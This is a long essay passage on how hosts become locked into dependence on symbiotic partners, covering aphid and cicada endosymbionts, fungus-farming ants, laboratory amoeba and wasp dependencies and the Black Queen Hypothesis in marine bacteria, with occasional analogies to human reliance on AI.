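In the cedar aphid, *Buchnera* and *Serratia* have each lost part of the pathway for making the amino acid tryptophan. *Buchnera* makes an intermediate compound, which *Serratia* turns into tryptophan for both bacteria and the aphid. The aphid probably gained *Serratia* as a second supplier after *Buchnera* lost the ability to make a vitamin. It now needs both bacteria, so adding a supplier did not give it a lasting backup.

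### The evolutionary rabbit hole

Bennett and Moran call this kind of commitment an evolutionary "rabbit hole". An insect acquires an inherited bacterium that lets it live on a new food, and its descendants adapt to the bacterium's constant presence. Aphids, for example, have lost an immune pathway that targets bacteria of *Buchnera*'s general type. Meanwhile, the bacterium deteriorates, and insects that can compensate for the damage leave more offspring. Their support makes still more of the bacterium's genes unnecessary. In mealybugs and psyllids, the insect's genome now contains genes for building the bacterium's outer envelope.

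Natural selection can also favor bacteria that are worse for the insect. A variant that multiplies faster but supplies fewer nutrients may spread within one insect and enter more of her eggs. Her descendants then do worse than those of other insects, which limits the variant's spread. Bennett and Moran expect hosts to evolve controls against such variants, though biologists have studied these controls in only a few insects.

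The host therefore becomes more dependent on a deteriorating bacterium. There is strong evidence that the bacterium decays and the host compensates, but it is less certain that this process drives insects to extinction. Bennett and Moran think it sometimes might, because a weakened bacterium restricts where its host can live and what the host can eat. But they note that most of these partnerships are millions of years old, so new species must often have formed faster than old ones died out.

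They describe the path as "generally irreversible". The phrase better describes an insect's dependence on having some symbiont than its dependence on a particular one, because their paper lists many insects that added or replaced a symbiont.

### Hodgkinia divides its work

McCutcheon and colleagues sequenced the bacterium *Hodgkinia* from a North American cicada and found 189 genes in 143,795 letters of DNA, one of the smallest genomes then known. Biologists later found that in some other cicadas *Hodgkinia* has split into several lineages, none of which can perform all of its functions alone.

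A split can begin with two groups of *Hodgkinia* cells in the same cicada, each with a full set of genes. If one group loses the gene for one nutrient and the other loses the gene for another, the cicada still receives both nutrients, so selection does little to remove either loss. But the cicada then needs both groups, and each further split adds another partner it can't do without, while adding no new nutrient.

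Gil and Latorre report that one ancestral lineage of *Hodgkinia* has split at least six times in the Chilean cicada genus *Tettigades* over the last four million years. A single insect can carry two to six of the resulting lineages. The splitting is more extreme in the periodical cicadas of North America. National Geographic reported that researchers had identified 17 different circles of *Hodgkinia* DNA in the 13-year cicada, none with a complete set of genes, and that one of them guessed the true number was between 20 and 50. At least four of the circles were in separate cells.

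Every egg now has to receive all the necessary lineages, including the rare ones. Suppose a lineage makes up a fraction p of a mother's *Hodgkinia* cells, and she passes n cells to each egg at random. The chance that an egg misses that lineage is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a lineage makes up 0.25% of the bacterial cells, about 8% of eggs would receive none of it when each egg gets 1,000 cells, compared with only about one egg in 22,000 when each gets 4,000.

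In *Changes in Endosymbiont Complexity Drive Host-Level Compensatory Adaptations in Cicadas*, Campbell, Łukasik and colleagues (2018) simulated this problem for a *Tettigades* species with six lineages, the most common 69 times as abundant as the rarest. A mother would have to pass more than 500 *Hodgkinia* cells to each egg to guarantee it at least one of each lineage, and more than 8,000 to guarantee it at least 50 of each. A periodical cicada with about 30 lineages would need four to five times as many cells in either case.

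They then estimated the number of *Hodgkinia* cells in real eggs from microscope images. A species with one *Hodgkinia* lineage passed on about 4,900 cells per egg, the species with six lineages about 12,000, and a periodical cicada about 30,000. Only the periodical cicada's count was significantly higher than the others. *Sulcia*, which has not split, showed no such increase, so periodical cicadas were not putting more of every microbe into their eggs.

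The mothers seem to compensate successfully, since all the *Tettigades* eggs that Campbell and colleagues tested contained every known lineage. The researchers suspect that supplying so many extra bacteria is a major burden on the cicada, but they did not measure its effect on survival or reproduction.

### Former parasites take over

Many cicadas no longer have *Hodgkinia*. *Recurrent symbiont recruitment from fungal parasites in cicadas* (Matsuura, Moriyama and colleagues, 2018) examined 219 insects from 24 Japanese species. Every species had *Sulcia*, but only nine had *Hodgkinia*. The other 15 had a yeast-like fungus instead, and no individual had both the fungus and *Hodgkinia*.

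The fungi are close relatives of *Ophiocordyceps* species that infect and kill cicadas. Some of these parasites fall among the beneficial fungi on the family tree, which suggests that parasites became partners more than once. Matsuura and colleagues could not rule out that some beneficial fungi had instead turned back into parasites, but they thought this less likely. They estimated that fungi had replaced *Hodgkinia* at least three times, and that one fungus had later replaced another at least three times. Huang, Zhou and colleagues later counted five and seven.

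The cicadas still need the nutrients that *Hodgkinia* used to make. Matsuura and colleagues sequenced the fungus from one species, *Meimuna opalifera*, and found about 7,000 protein-coding genes. These encode complete pathways for making histidine, methionine and the B vitamins, so the fungus can probably make all the nutrients *Hodgkinia* did, and others. The genome does not show how much of each nutrient reaches the cicada, but these insects live on the same nutrient-poor diet without *Hodgkinia*.

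The cicada therefore still had the same need after it lost *Hodgkinia*, which had been indispensable only while nothing else in the cicada could do its job. Changing partners did not make the cicada independent, and switching AI suppliers could not by itself make people independent of AI.

### What made replacement possible

Replacing the bacteria required a suitable newcomer. Young cicadas spend years feeding on roots in damp soil, where they regularly meet fungal parasites. Of the roughly 240 species of *Ophiocordyceps* and its relatives known from Japan, more than 30 attack cicadas. These fungi could already evade an insect's immune system. Before killing their host, they multiply in its body fluid as yeast-like cells that closely resemble the beneficial fungi. Matsuura and colleagues suggest that milder variants stayed in this form instead of killing the cicada, though nobody has observed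 the change.

The fungus also needed a place to live in the cicada and a way into its eggs. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Segregation of endosymbionts in complex symbiotic system of cicadas*, found the fungus in the fat body, a tissue surrounding the organs that house *Sulcia*. In some species it also lives in the outer layer of those organs. *Hodgkinia* normally occupies their centre, so a fungus could have settled there without first displacing it. The fungus now enters the eggs together with *Sulcia*. Matsuura and colleagues regard reaching the eggs as a substantial obstacle for a former parasite, which would otherwise have to infect each generation afresh.

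A cicada could hardly survive for long without a partner to supply its nutrients, so the old and new partners probably overlapped. The Japanese survey found no cicada at that stage, but other insects show what it may have looked like. Gil and Latorre describe leafhoppers that have a fungus alongside both of their ancient bacteria. In some spittlebugs, a newer bacterium lives in different cells from those that housed the bacterium it replaced, so Bennett and Moran concluded that the two had once coexisted.

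*Hodgkinia*'s decay may have given the fungi an advantage. In the Japanese cicadas that still have *Hodgkinia*, its genome shows signs of fragmentation. But decay does not guarantee replacement. Periodical cicadas have kept some of the most fragmented *Hodgkinia* known, even though their young spend 13 or 17 years in the soil. It is unclear why no fungus has replaced it in these cicadas.

*Hodgkinia* survives in the cicadas that kept it, but the replaced lineages almost certainly died out, because they passed only from mother to young and had far too few genes to survive outside their hosts. Michalik, Franco and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent extreme reductive evolution in ancient planthopper symbioses*, note that the smallest artificial genome able to support a bacterium growing by itself has 531,000 letters, more than three times as many as the *Hodgkinia* genome that McCutcheon and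 colleagues sequenced.

The new fungi may also be losing their independence. Matsuura and colleagues tried to grow fungi from six cicada species and succeeded only with the one from *Meimuna opalifera*, probably because that partnership is recent. Even that fungus needed more than a month at 25°C to form colonies a few millimetres wide.

### Replacement in other insects

*Buchnera* has proved harder to displace. By 2019, Gil and Latorre knew of only two groups of aphids that had replaced it. One group now has a yeast-like fungus, and the other has a bacterium, *Skilesia alterna*, whose 1.32-million-letter genome already shows signs of decay. Grain weevils also replaced a bacterium that had colonised the ancestors of weevils about 125 million years ago.

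Even *Sulcia*, which has lived with cicadas, leafhoppers and their relatives for about 260 million years, can be replaced. Nishino, Tanahashi and colleagues (2016), in *Fungal and bacterial endosymbionts of eared leafhoppers of the subfamily Ledrinae*, concluded that a fungus had replaced it in some of these insects. Huang, Wang and colleagues cite an early description of two such leafhoppers that had lost both ancient bacteria and the organs that had housed them. Age may give a partnership more time to become deeply integrated, but it does not protect either partner from replacement.

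### The smallest genomes

A partner can also lose most of its role without disappearing. Michalik and colleagues studied 149 species of planthopper, another group of sap-feeding insects, and found the smallest bacterial genomes known outside organelles in *Vidania*, which has lived with planthoppers for about 263 million years. One strain has 50,141 letters of DNA and 68 protein-coding genes with known functions. Another has 52,460 letters and 62 such genes. The strains shrank to this size independently, from an ancestor with about three times as much DNA.

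The ancestral *Vidania* helped make seven amino acids. These two tiny strains make only phenylalanine, which insects use to harden and darken their outer covering. Both of their hosts have lost *Sulcia* but have other bacteria with nearly complete sets of amino acid genes. In one host, the newcomer is *Tokpelaia*. Its arrival often coincides with the decay of older partners, according to *Contrasting Genomic Trajectories of Bartonellaceae Symbionts of Planthoppers*. It is less clear whether the newcomer caused the decay or filled an existing gap.

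Michalik and colleagues argue that once a genome is this small, further losses usually reflect a change in the host's circumstances rather than chance alone. Another microbe may provide the same function, the host may acquire the gene, or the host's way of life may make the function unnecessary. Some planthoppers with reduced *Vidania*, for instance, feed on fungi when young. The researchers found no substitute for many of the lost genes, though their samples could have missed microbes elsewhere in the body.

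The partnership between a sap-feeding insect and its bacteria could have several futures. It may become stable, as it has with mitochondria, or keep deteriorating until the insect dies out. New bacteria may replace the old ones, but the insect would still be dependent, and the new bacteria would probably begin to decay too. Or the insect may stop needing what the bacteria provide. Some leafhoppers of the subfamily Typhlocybinae may have ended their dependence this way, since they switched from drinking sap to eating the contents of leaf cells and seem to have lost their ancient bacteria.

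## Fungus-farming ants: a commitment with no known reversal

Some leafhoppers may have ended their dependence on bacteria by changing what they eat. Fungus-farming ants, which grow fungus in their nests for food, descend from ants that hunted and gathered, but biologists know of no farming lineage that has gone back to hunting and gathering. In *The coevolution of fungus-ant agriculture*, Schultz, Sosa-Calvo and colleagues (2024) count 247 living species of these ants, all of which depend on their gardens.

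Researchers often attribute this to a genetic loss. Early in the history of farming, the ants stopped making the amino acid arginine and came to rely on the fungus for it. The evidence for the loss is good, but the loss alone probably could not have kept the ants farming.

### From hunting to leaf-cutting

Nygaard, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Reciprocal genomic evolution in the ant–fungus agricultural symbiosis*, compared the genomes of seven farming ants and genetic data from their fungi. They dated three major transitions. Branstetter, Ješovnik and colleagues (2017), in *Dry habitats were crucibles of domestication in the evolution of agriculture*, and Schultz and colleagues later produced dates from many more species. The table gives the estimates in millions of years ago:

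| Stage | What changed | Nygaard and colleagues | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First farmers | Ants came to depend on fungus gardens | 55–60 | Branstetter and colleagues: 57–61; Schultz and colleagues: about 67 |
| Domesticated fungus | One fungus lost the ability to live in the wild | about 30 | Branstetter and colleagues: 27–31; Schultz and colleagues: about 27 |
| Leaf-cutting ants | Ants fed their gardens mainly on fresh leaves | about 15 | Branstetter and colleagues: 18–19 |

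The other dates for the first farmers fall well within the margin of the estimate by Schultz and colleagues, which is about 13 million years either way. They connect the origin of farming with the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, which shut down photosynthesis for months and left fungi with plenty of dead matter to grow on. Ants that ate fungus would have had an advantage, but the margin is too wide for the date alone to establish the connection.

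Branstetter and colleagues think the farming ants' ancestors were generalists that ate whatever food they could find. The farmers' closest living relatives became specialised predators, many with jaws that snap shut, and have no known association with fungi.

Farming probably grew out of a looser relationship with fungi. Schultz and colleagues found that a fungus from the debris wall of a nest of *Wasmannia auropunctata*, an ant that does not farm, belongs to a group that other ants cultivate. They suggest that the farmers' ancestors carried such fungi to rubbish piles in or near their nests and ate some of what grew there. If so, fungus was an optional food before it became necessary, though no living farming ant remains at that stage.

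The first farming ants probably lived in small colonies and fed their gardens on dead plant material and insect droppings, as many species still do. About 30 million years later, one of their fungi became fully domesticated, with changes that helped the ants but would have harmed it in the wild. It now produces swollen, nutrient-rich tips called gongylidia, which the ants harvest.

Branstetter and colleagues propose that drought made this possible. Free-living relatives of the ants' fungi grow in wet forests, where they can interbreed with fungi from the gardens. Ants that moved into seasonally dry habitats took their fungi with them. The fungi survived inside the humid nests but had no wild relatives nearby to interbreed with. The researchers inferred these ancient habitats from where living species are found, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

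Leaf-cutters took farming to a far larger scale. *The Evolutionary Innovation of Nutritional Symbioses in Leaf-Cutter Ants* (Aylward, Currie and Suen, 2012) reports that some farming ants live in colonies of a few dozen workers, while the largest leaf-cutter colonies have more than 8 million. In some ecosystems, leaf-cutters harvest up to 17% of the leaf biomass.

### Dependent ants and independent fungi

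For perhaps 30 million years, the ants were obligate partners while their fungi were still facultative. This assumes that the first farmers resembled the 85 living species that still practise the oldest kind of farming. These ants cannot do without a garden, but collectors have found mushrooms of some of the fungal species they grow in the wild, apparently without ants. According to Branstetter and colleagues, the garden fungi also interbreed freely with wild populations.

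The ants came to depend on the fungus even though they managed it. They planted it, fed it, weeded the garden and carried pieces of the fungus to new nests. People who own and direct AI systems could likewise become unable to do without them.

Because the fungus could live without the ants, wild populations served as a reserve for them. According to Aylward and colleagues, ants that practise the older kinds of farming seem to have taken new fungi from the environment several times in their history. Domestication removed that reserve. Collectors have found mushrooms of the domesticated fungi only in association with ant nests, so a colony that loses its garden would have to get a replacement from other ants.

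### What the fungus lost

A fungus that lives on dead plants needs enzymes to break them down. Nygaard and colleagues found that the domesticated fungi have fewer of these enzymes than a fungus from an older kind of farm. The largest gap is in the enzymes that digest lignin, the tough material in wood and bark. Genes for an important part of this machinery are missing from all the domesticated fungi they examined, although the neighboring genes remain. The researchers conclude that the losses probably prevented the fungus from living independently on dead matter.

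The ants' behaviour fits these losses. Leaf-cutters of the genus *Atta* leave behind the lignin-rich central ribs of leaves and pile up large heaps of old fungus and the plant material it could not digest.

*Genomic Signatures of Domestication in a Fungus Obligately Farmed by Leafcutter Ants* (Leal-Dutra, Vizueta and colleagues, 2024) estimated when the fungi lost other genes by comparing garden fungi with free-living relatives and counting groups of related genes. The fungi lost 106 groups and gained 7 when ants began to cultivate them, lost 568 and gained 40 at the transition to gongylidia, and lost 63 and gained 51 at the transition to leaf-cutting. The early losses included genes for coping with stress and poisons, perhaps because ants screen out toxic material before it reaches the garden. The comparison included only one fungus from an older kind of farm, so the division of these changes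 between stages is approximate.

The largest loss by far came with gongylidia, the fungus's swollen, nutritious tips. Leal-Dutra and colleagues compare them to the enlarged fruits of human crops and think gongylidia would probably be a handicap in the wild.

Even so, this fungus has kept abilities that *Buchnera*, the aphids' bacterium, has lost. To obtain DNA, the researchers grew the leaf-cutters' fungus without ants, first on nutrient jelly and then in broth for 30 days. In nature, the fungus depends on ants for digestible food and protection from competitors, but its cells can also live and multiply in a laboratory that provides both.

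Ants may also lack complete control over the fungus's reproduction. The University of Texas at Austin's *Fungus does not depend on fungus farming ants for reproduction researchers say* (2006) describes a study of leaf-cutter gardens on Guadeloupe. The fungi there had kept the cellular machinery for sexual reproduction, and their genes showed signs of recombination. Ulrich Mueller, one of the researchers, concluded that the fungi "occasionally have a life of their own" and sometimes disperse without ants.

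Leal-Dutra and colleagues found large genetic differences between fungi from three leaf-cutter species, two of them from Panama. They took this as evidence that the fungi pass from one ant generation to the next as clones and rarely mix. This is compatible with the evidence of recombination if exchange is occasional, or happens mostly between colonies of one ant species. Recombination shows that fungi from different gardens came into contact, but not that the fungus can survive long in the wild.

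### The missing arginine genes

The ants' best-known loss affects the last two steps in making arginine. The enzyme argininosuccinate synthase carries out the first of these steps, starting from the compound citrulline, and argininosuccinate lyase carries out the second. Other ants for which data exist have working genes for both enzymes.

Nygaard and colleagues infer that the lyase gene disappeared first, probably in the earliest farmers. Several ant genomes still contain broken remains of the synthase gene, which suggests it decayed later. The lyase catalyzes the last step in making arginine, and the synthase catalyzes the step before it. Once the lyase was lost, the synthase could no longer help produce arginine, so relaxed selection would explain its later decay.

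All seven ants belong to one of the two main branches of the farming ants' family tree, so the genes might have disappeared after the branches separated. Ješovnik, González and Schultz (2016), in *Phylogenomics and Divergence Dating of Fungus-Farming Ants*, therefore examined *Apterostigma megacephala*, from the other branch. They found neither gene, so the common ancestor of all farming ants had probably already lost both.

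They searched for RNA copies of active genes in adult workers, but these two genes are more active in larvae, so an inactive gene could have looked missing. However, the same search did find two other genes involved in using arginine.

The two branches could also have lost the genes separately. *A. megacephala* grows the leaf-cutters' fungus, which it acquired relatively recently, and its arginine genes might have decayed only afterward. Ješovnik and colleagues think this unlikely because *Cyphomyrmex costatus*, which grows an undomesticated fungus, also lacks both genes. They still call their evidence inconclusive until someone examines larvae and more species.

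### Did losing arginine make farming irreversible?

Nygaard and colleagues write that the deficiency "may have precluded independent life" and that farming "probably became irreversible" when it arose. Branstetter and colleagues say more definitely that the loss committed the ants to farming.

This argument has a gap. An ant that cannot make arginine must get it from food, but the food need not be fungus. Animal protein also contains arginine, so a farming ant that returned to hunting would get it from its prey.

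Insects in general also seem to need arginine in their diet. According to *The loss of the urea cycle and ornithine metabolism*, they have lost the complete urea cycle, the set of reactions through which many animals make arginine. Citrulline, the starting point for the two steps that farming ants lost, is a product of arginine breakdown, so the ants' ancestors may have used those steps mainly to recycle arginine they had eaten. If so, they depended on dietary arginine while they were still hunters, and farming ants lost a way to recycle arginine rather than an independent source of it.

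Fungus-farming ants may not be short of arginine. Sapountzis, Zhukova and colleagues (2018), in *Reconstructing the functions of endosymbiotic Mollicutes in fungus-growing ants*, found that two kinds of bacteria living in these ants have genes for breaking it down. They suggest that the fungus supplies varying amounts of arginine, sometimes more than the ants need, and that the bacteria break down the excess. Green, Klepacki and Klassen (2025), in *Isolation and characterization of mollicute symbionts from a fungus-growing ant*, point out that this idea came from gene sequences and that nobody had yet tested it experimentally.

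The loss is therefore better evidence that the ants were already committed than an explanation of why they stayed committed. It suggests that fungus had become such a reliable part of their diet that broken arginine genes did little harm. Returning to hunting would have required other changes, some of which may have been harder.

### Other obstacles to hunting

Feeding the young may be the biggest obstacle to a return to hunting. Sapountzis and colleagues report that the larvae depend completely on fungus, while workers also drink sap and fruit juice. Workers cannot swallow solid pieces of prey because a filter in the mouth stops particles larger than about a tenth of a millimetre. But other ants have this filter too, so it cannot by itself prevent hunting. A colony would need larvae that could grow on prey, or workers that could turn prey into suitable food for them.

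The ants' digestion has also adapted to fungus. Nygaard and colleagues found signs of natural selection in the enzymes that break down chitin, a tough substance in fungal cell walls. One has lost a section that often attaches such enzymes to the gut lining, and it now works in fluid from glands near the mouth. It is unclear how much this would hinder an ant that hunted insects, since they contain chitin too. Many other gene families shrank when farming began, which suggests the new diet made some of them unnecessary.

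A varied diet could also expose the ants to more toxins. Ješovnik and colleagues counted genes of the cytochrome P450 family, many of which help to break down toxins. They found 31 in *A. megacephala* and between 38 and 42 in three other farming species, whereas two ant species that do not farm have 107 and 136. The counts for the farmers may be somewhat low, because they too include only genes active in workers. The honey bee, another insect with a specialised diet, has 62.

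Behaviour is harder to reconstruct from genes. Farming ants still leave the nest to collect material, but to live by hunting they would also have to find, overpower and carry home enough prey, and compete with ants that had never stopped hunting and had kept improving at it. However, a lineage would not need to give up its garden at once. Workers already take some liquid food from outside, so a colony could in principle add prey to its diet while still feeding its young on fungus.

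Colony size would have become an obstacle to giving up farming only long after the ants had committed to it. A few dozen ants might find enough prey to live on, but a colony of several million could hardly do so. Leaf-cutters cannot digest leaves themselves, but the fungus gives them access to the food in leaves, which are far more plentiful than prey. By making such large colonies possible, farming gave the ants a new reason to depend on it.

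### Did farming pay at first?

Evidence about the ants' metabolism complicates another possible explanation, that they kept farming because it was a better way to live. Judging from living species that practise the older kinds of farming, early farming ants used less energy for their body mass than hunting and gathering ants. Energy use returned to normal levels only when ants took up the domesticated fungus, roughly 30 million years after farming began.

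Nygaard and colleagues interpret the lower rates as a sign that early farming was inefficient, and compare this with the poorer health of early human farmers. On that reading, the ants kept farming for tens of millions of years despite serious drawbacks. If hunting would have served them better, something must have prevented them from returning to it.

Shik, Santos and colleagues (2014) offer a different interpretation in *Metabolism And The Rise Of Fungus Cultivation By Ants*. Farming colonies kept more of their living tissue in the garden and less in the ants, which the researchers propose gave the colonies an advantage in storing energy. A low metabolic rate could then have saved energy rather than held the ants back. The researchers list assumptions that still need testing, including how farming efficiency affects a colony's success. Until these are tested, the metabolic evidence cannot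 show whether the ants were unable to return to hunting or had nothing to gain from it.

### New crops but no return

Ants committed to farming still came to grow different crops. About 21 million years ago, some began growing coral fungi, which belong to a different family from the fungi the first farmers grew. Another group grows fungus in a yeast-like form.

Leaf-cutters also changed crops. Nygaard and colleagues found that *Leucoagaricus gongylophorus*, the domesticated fungus that most leaf-cutters now grow, descends from a fungus grown by related ants of the genus *Trachymyrmex*. Leaf-cutters acquired its ancestor less than 10 million years ago, after their two main genera, *Atta* and *Acromyrmex*, had separated, so they must have grown another crop before it. The new fungus's cells contain many sets of genes, as do those of many high-yielding human crops, and the researchers suspect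 that this helped leaf-cutters become so successful.

Like the cicadas that replaced *Hodgkinia* with a fungus, the leaf-cutters changed partners but kept the same basic need. But their new fungus came from other farming ants, so it was already adapted to life in an ant nest. The switch was possible because different ants were growing different crops. Most leaf-cutters now grow the same fungal species, so if it fails, they have fewer alternatives among the crops of their close relatives.

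The lack of known reversals is unlikely to be just a failure to look. If a farming lineage had gone back to hunting and survived, its DNA would place it among the farmers on the ants' family tree. Schultz and colleagues' tree, which includes 208 farming ants, clearly shows lineages that adopted new fungi but none that gave up farming.

The absence of a known reversal among 247 species is weaker evidence than that number might suggest, because all of them inherited their commitment to farming from the same ancestor. A lineage that returned to hunting and then died out might also have left no trace. The record supports the view that successful returns have been extremely rare over some 60 million years, but it does not show that they are impossible. Raising larvae on prey, with enough arginine and no fungus, would test more directly whether the ants could still live without their gardens.

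## Dependence that evolved in the laboratory

Biologists have to infer from living species and their genes how the ants became committed to farming. In the laboratory, researchers have occasionally watched a dependence arise within years, and they can also remove one partner to see what the other can still do.

### Amoebae that came to need an infection

Kwang Jeon studied *Amoeba proteus*, a large single-celled organism that normally lives without bacterial partners. Bacteria infected one laboratory strain and killed most of the amoebae. A few survived with bacteria living permanently inside them, and their descendants eventually could not live without the infection. *Growth and electron microscopic studies on an experimentally established bacterial endosymbiosis* (Ahn and Jeon, 1979) reports that this dependence took "a few years" to develop. Ahn and Jeon then deliberately infected another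 strain with the same bacteria, which again escaped digestion. *Wolbachia, bottled water, and the dark side of symbiosis* (Sullivan, 2017) reports that repeating the infection produced the same dependence.

Lorch and Jeon (1980), in *Resuscitation of amebae deprived of essential symbiotes*, removed the bacteria from dependent amoebae by growing them at 26.5°C. The amoebae began to die. At first, injecting fresh bacteria could save them, so the heat alone was not what was killing them. After a longer time without bacteria, the injections no longer worked.

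The researchers moved nuclei between amoebae to find out which part of the cell had failed. A nucleus from an amoeba without bacteria survived in the cytoplasm (the rest of the cell's contents) of a normal cell, but a new nucleus could not revive cytoplasm that had lost its bacteria. The bacteria had apparently become a working part of the cytoplasm.

In a later transplant experiment, reported in *Nuclear Lethal Effect and Nucleocytoplasmic Incompatibility Induced by Endosymbionts in Amoeba proteus*, Lorch and Jeon (1982) put nuclei from uninfected amoebae into infected cytoplasm and tested them after one to ten cell cycles. Within a few divisions, a significant number of the nuclei had become incompatible with uninfected cytoplasm and lethal to amoebae of the strain they came from. The bacteria probably altered the nucleus more directly than through relaxed selection, which could hardly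 have caused genes to decay so quickly.

Sullivan describes one likely cause of the dependence. The infection suppressed an enzyme that amoebae need, S-adenosylmethionine synthetase, and the bacteria supplied their own version. If the amoeba's gene was still intact, switching it back on might have removed at least this part of the dependence, but the amoebae that lost their bacteria died without reactivating it.

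Sullivan thinks the bacteria probably never made the amoebae fitter, and uses the term "addictive symbiosis" for a partnership that creates a need where none existed. If a host cannot get rid of a microbe that disrupts one of its processes, mutations that compensate for the disruption will spread, but the process may then work properly only while the microbe is there. Sullivan compares this to bottled water, whose popularity has reduced demand for public drinking fountains. A 2015 plumbing code halved the number of fountains required in buildings, which leaves people more dependent on buying water. The comparison is loose, since bottled water has some advantages over fountains.

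### A wasp that cannot make eggs alone

The wasp *Asobara tabida* also depends on a partner that may never have helped it. It carries *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that lives inside the cells of many insects and passes from mother to offspring in the eggs. *Removing symbiotic Wolbachia bacteria specifically inhibits oogenesis in a parasitic wasp* (2001) describes 13 populations in which every wasp tested was infected. Females cured with antibiotics could not produce mature eggs, but they were otherwise normal in size and activity, and cured males were fertile. The treatment did not affect egg production in a closely related species that has no *Wolbachia*, so the antibiotic itself probably did not cause the failure.

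The wasps carry three strains of *Wolbachia*. In *Intra-individual coexistence of a Wolbachia strain required for host oogenesis*, Dedeine, Vavre and colleagues (2004) used low doses of antibiotic to breed lines with different combinations of strains. Females produced about 250 eggs each whether they had all three strains or only wAtab3. None of the 78 fully cured females examined had any eggs, and every female that had lost only wAtab3 was also sterile.

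A female wasp loses 250 eggs when the bacterium wAtab3 is removed, but this doesn't show how much her ancestors gained by acquiring it, because they must have made eggs before they had it. Kremer, Charif and colleagues (2012), in *Influence of Wolbachia on host gene expression in an obligatory symbiosis*, note that no other *Asobara* species needs *Wolbachia* to make eggs, which suggests that the dependence is recent.

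The strain wAtab3 could have spread without helping the wasp. When a male carries one of the other two strains and his mate does not, only about 22% of the fertilised eggs develop into adult daughters. Females that carry the same strain as the male avoid this loss, so infected families outcompete uninfected ones. wAtab3 may have spread along with these other strains. Dedeine and colleagues also consider it possible that wAtab3 increased egg production at first.

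They offer three explanations for the dependence, and the chance of escape differs between them:

- The bacterium leaves a toxin in the eggs and later supplies the antidote, so a daughter that does not inherit the bacterium is sterile. The wasp's own genes for making eggs are still intact, and it could escape by evolving resistance to the toxin.
- The bacterium took over a task in egg production, and the wasp's gene for that task decayed. In fruit flies, *Wolbachia* can restore fertility to females with a mutation that stops them making eggs, so a takeover of this kind is at least possible.
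- The bacterium disturbed egg production, and the wasp evolved gene variants that correct for the disturbance but work only when the bacterium is present.

Dedeine and colleagues think the dependence is probably permanent if the wasp's genes have changed as in the last two explanations. The experiments do not show which explanation is correct, and more than one could apply. Kremer and colleagues add that removing *Wolbachia* triggers cell death in the ovaries, and that the damage varies between populations. Cured females from a French population make no eggs, while those from a Canadian one make a few that die early.

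### Paramecium pairs from nature and from old cultures

Dependence also varied among the five pairings of *Paramecium* and the alga *Chlorella* that Minter and colleagues tested. They killed the algae inside some *Paramecium* cells with chemicals and bright light, and broke open others with ultrasound to release living algae. They then measured how well each partner grew alone:

| Pairing | *Paramecium* alone | *Chlorella* alone | Year collected, where reported |
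|---|---|---|---|
| 186b | Grew slowly | Grew | 2006 |
| HA1 | Grew slowly | Grew | 2010 |
| CT39 | Declined | Grew | |
| HK1 | Died | Grew | 1990 |
| Dd1 | Declined | Did not grow | 1995 |

The *Paramecium* needed its partner in three pairings, while the alga needed its partner in only one. This fits the researchers' earlier finding that *Paramecium* gains more from the partnership than the alga does. Dependence did not make the partnership more productive. The two *Paramecium* strains that could live alone had the highest maximum growth rates when grown with their algae, significantly higher than that of HK1, which could not survive alone.

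The collection dates suggest some of the dependence may have evolved in captivity, since the two independent pairings had spent the least time in laboratories. In steady light, with the partner always present, neither organism would have much use for the ability to live alone. But with so few pairings, the pattern could easily be a coincidence. Nobody tested HK1 or Dd1 when they were first collected, so they may already have been dependent in the wild.

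### When losing a gene pays

The bacteria in amoebae and wasps live inside their hosts, but free-living microbes can also come to depend on their neighbours, and losing an ability is sometimes an immediate advantage. *The Black Queen Hypothesis* (Morris, Lenski and Zinser, 2012) offers an explanation, named after the queen of spades, the card that players of Hearts usually try to avoid being left with. Some jobs use a lot of resources but are "leaky", meaning that an organism doing the job for itself unavoidably benefits others nearby. An organism can save resources by stopping such a job, as long as enough of its neighbours continue.

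Their main example is *Prochlorococcus*, one of the most abundant photosynthetic organisms in the ocean. Sunlight produces hydrogen peroxide in seawater, and within a few hours filtered seawater can accumulate enough to kill a pure culture of *Prochlorococcus*. Many related bacteria make an enzyme that destroys hydrogen peroxide, but *Prochlorococcus* has lost the gene for it. It survives because other microbes remove the peroxide from their own cells, which also lowers the level in the water around them.

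Morris and colleagues compare the benefit of losing a gene, B, with its cost, C:

B = (Q(ancestor) − Q(mutant)) / Q(ancestor)

C = (k(needed) − k) / k(needed)

Each cell needs an amount Q of a scarce resource. A mutant that cannot survive alone relies on its neighbours to do a job it needs done. They do this job at rate k, and the mutant needs a rate of k(needed) to grow fully. The mutant spreads if B is greater than C.

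The missing enzyme contains a lot of iron, and *Prochlorococcus* saves about 0.2% of its iron by not making it, so B is 0.002. Where iron limits growth, a cell that would otherwise double once a day (a growth rate of 0.69 per day) gains an advantage of 0.002 × 0.69, or about 0.0014 per day. Suppose one mutant without the enzyme appears in a world population of 10²⁵ cells. For mutants to make up 99% of the population, their ratio to cells that still make the enzyme must rise from 1:10²⁵ to 99:1. At 0.0014 per day, this takes ln(99 × 10²⁵) / 0.0014, or roughly 45,000 days. A 0.2% saving in iron could therefore spread through one of the largest populations on Earth in a little over 120 years.

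However, such a small saving benefits the mutant only if its neighbours provide almost all the help it needs. For C to stay below 0.002, they must remove hydrogen peroxide at 99.8% or more of the rate the mutant needs. This can limit how far the gene loss spreads if the mutants' own ancestors are the only helpers, because the mutants stop spreading once too few ancestors remain. But if unrelated species provide enough help, the mutants can completely replace their ancestors, leaving the species with no working copy of the gene.

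Even then, recovery may be possible but not worthwhile. *Prochlorococcus* seems to acquire genes from other bacteria about as readily as many species, and this gene often moves between species. Morris and colleagues infer from its absence that regaining it would bring no net benefit. The hypothesis also predicts that one loss will encourage others, because a cell that has cut its total needs gains proportionally more from the next saving of the same size. Further losses make the gap between the organisms that do the job and those that rely on them harder to close.

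This dependence does not require cooperation. *Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities* (2024) stresses that the helpers are passive and that a simple loss of function can create the dependence.

### Measuring the advantage in bacteria

Experiments with *E. coli* show how much the result depends on supply. *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities* (Ramesh, Fara and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evolution experiments in which bacteria that had lost the ability to make an amino acid could outcompete ordinary ones if the medium contained enough of it. Ramesh and colleagues measured the growth of individual cells in tiny chambers. They used three mutants, each unable to make one amino acid (methionine, tryptophan or proline), and mixed each with ordinary bacteria so that about one cell in ten was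 a mutant.

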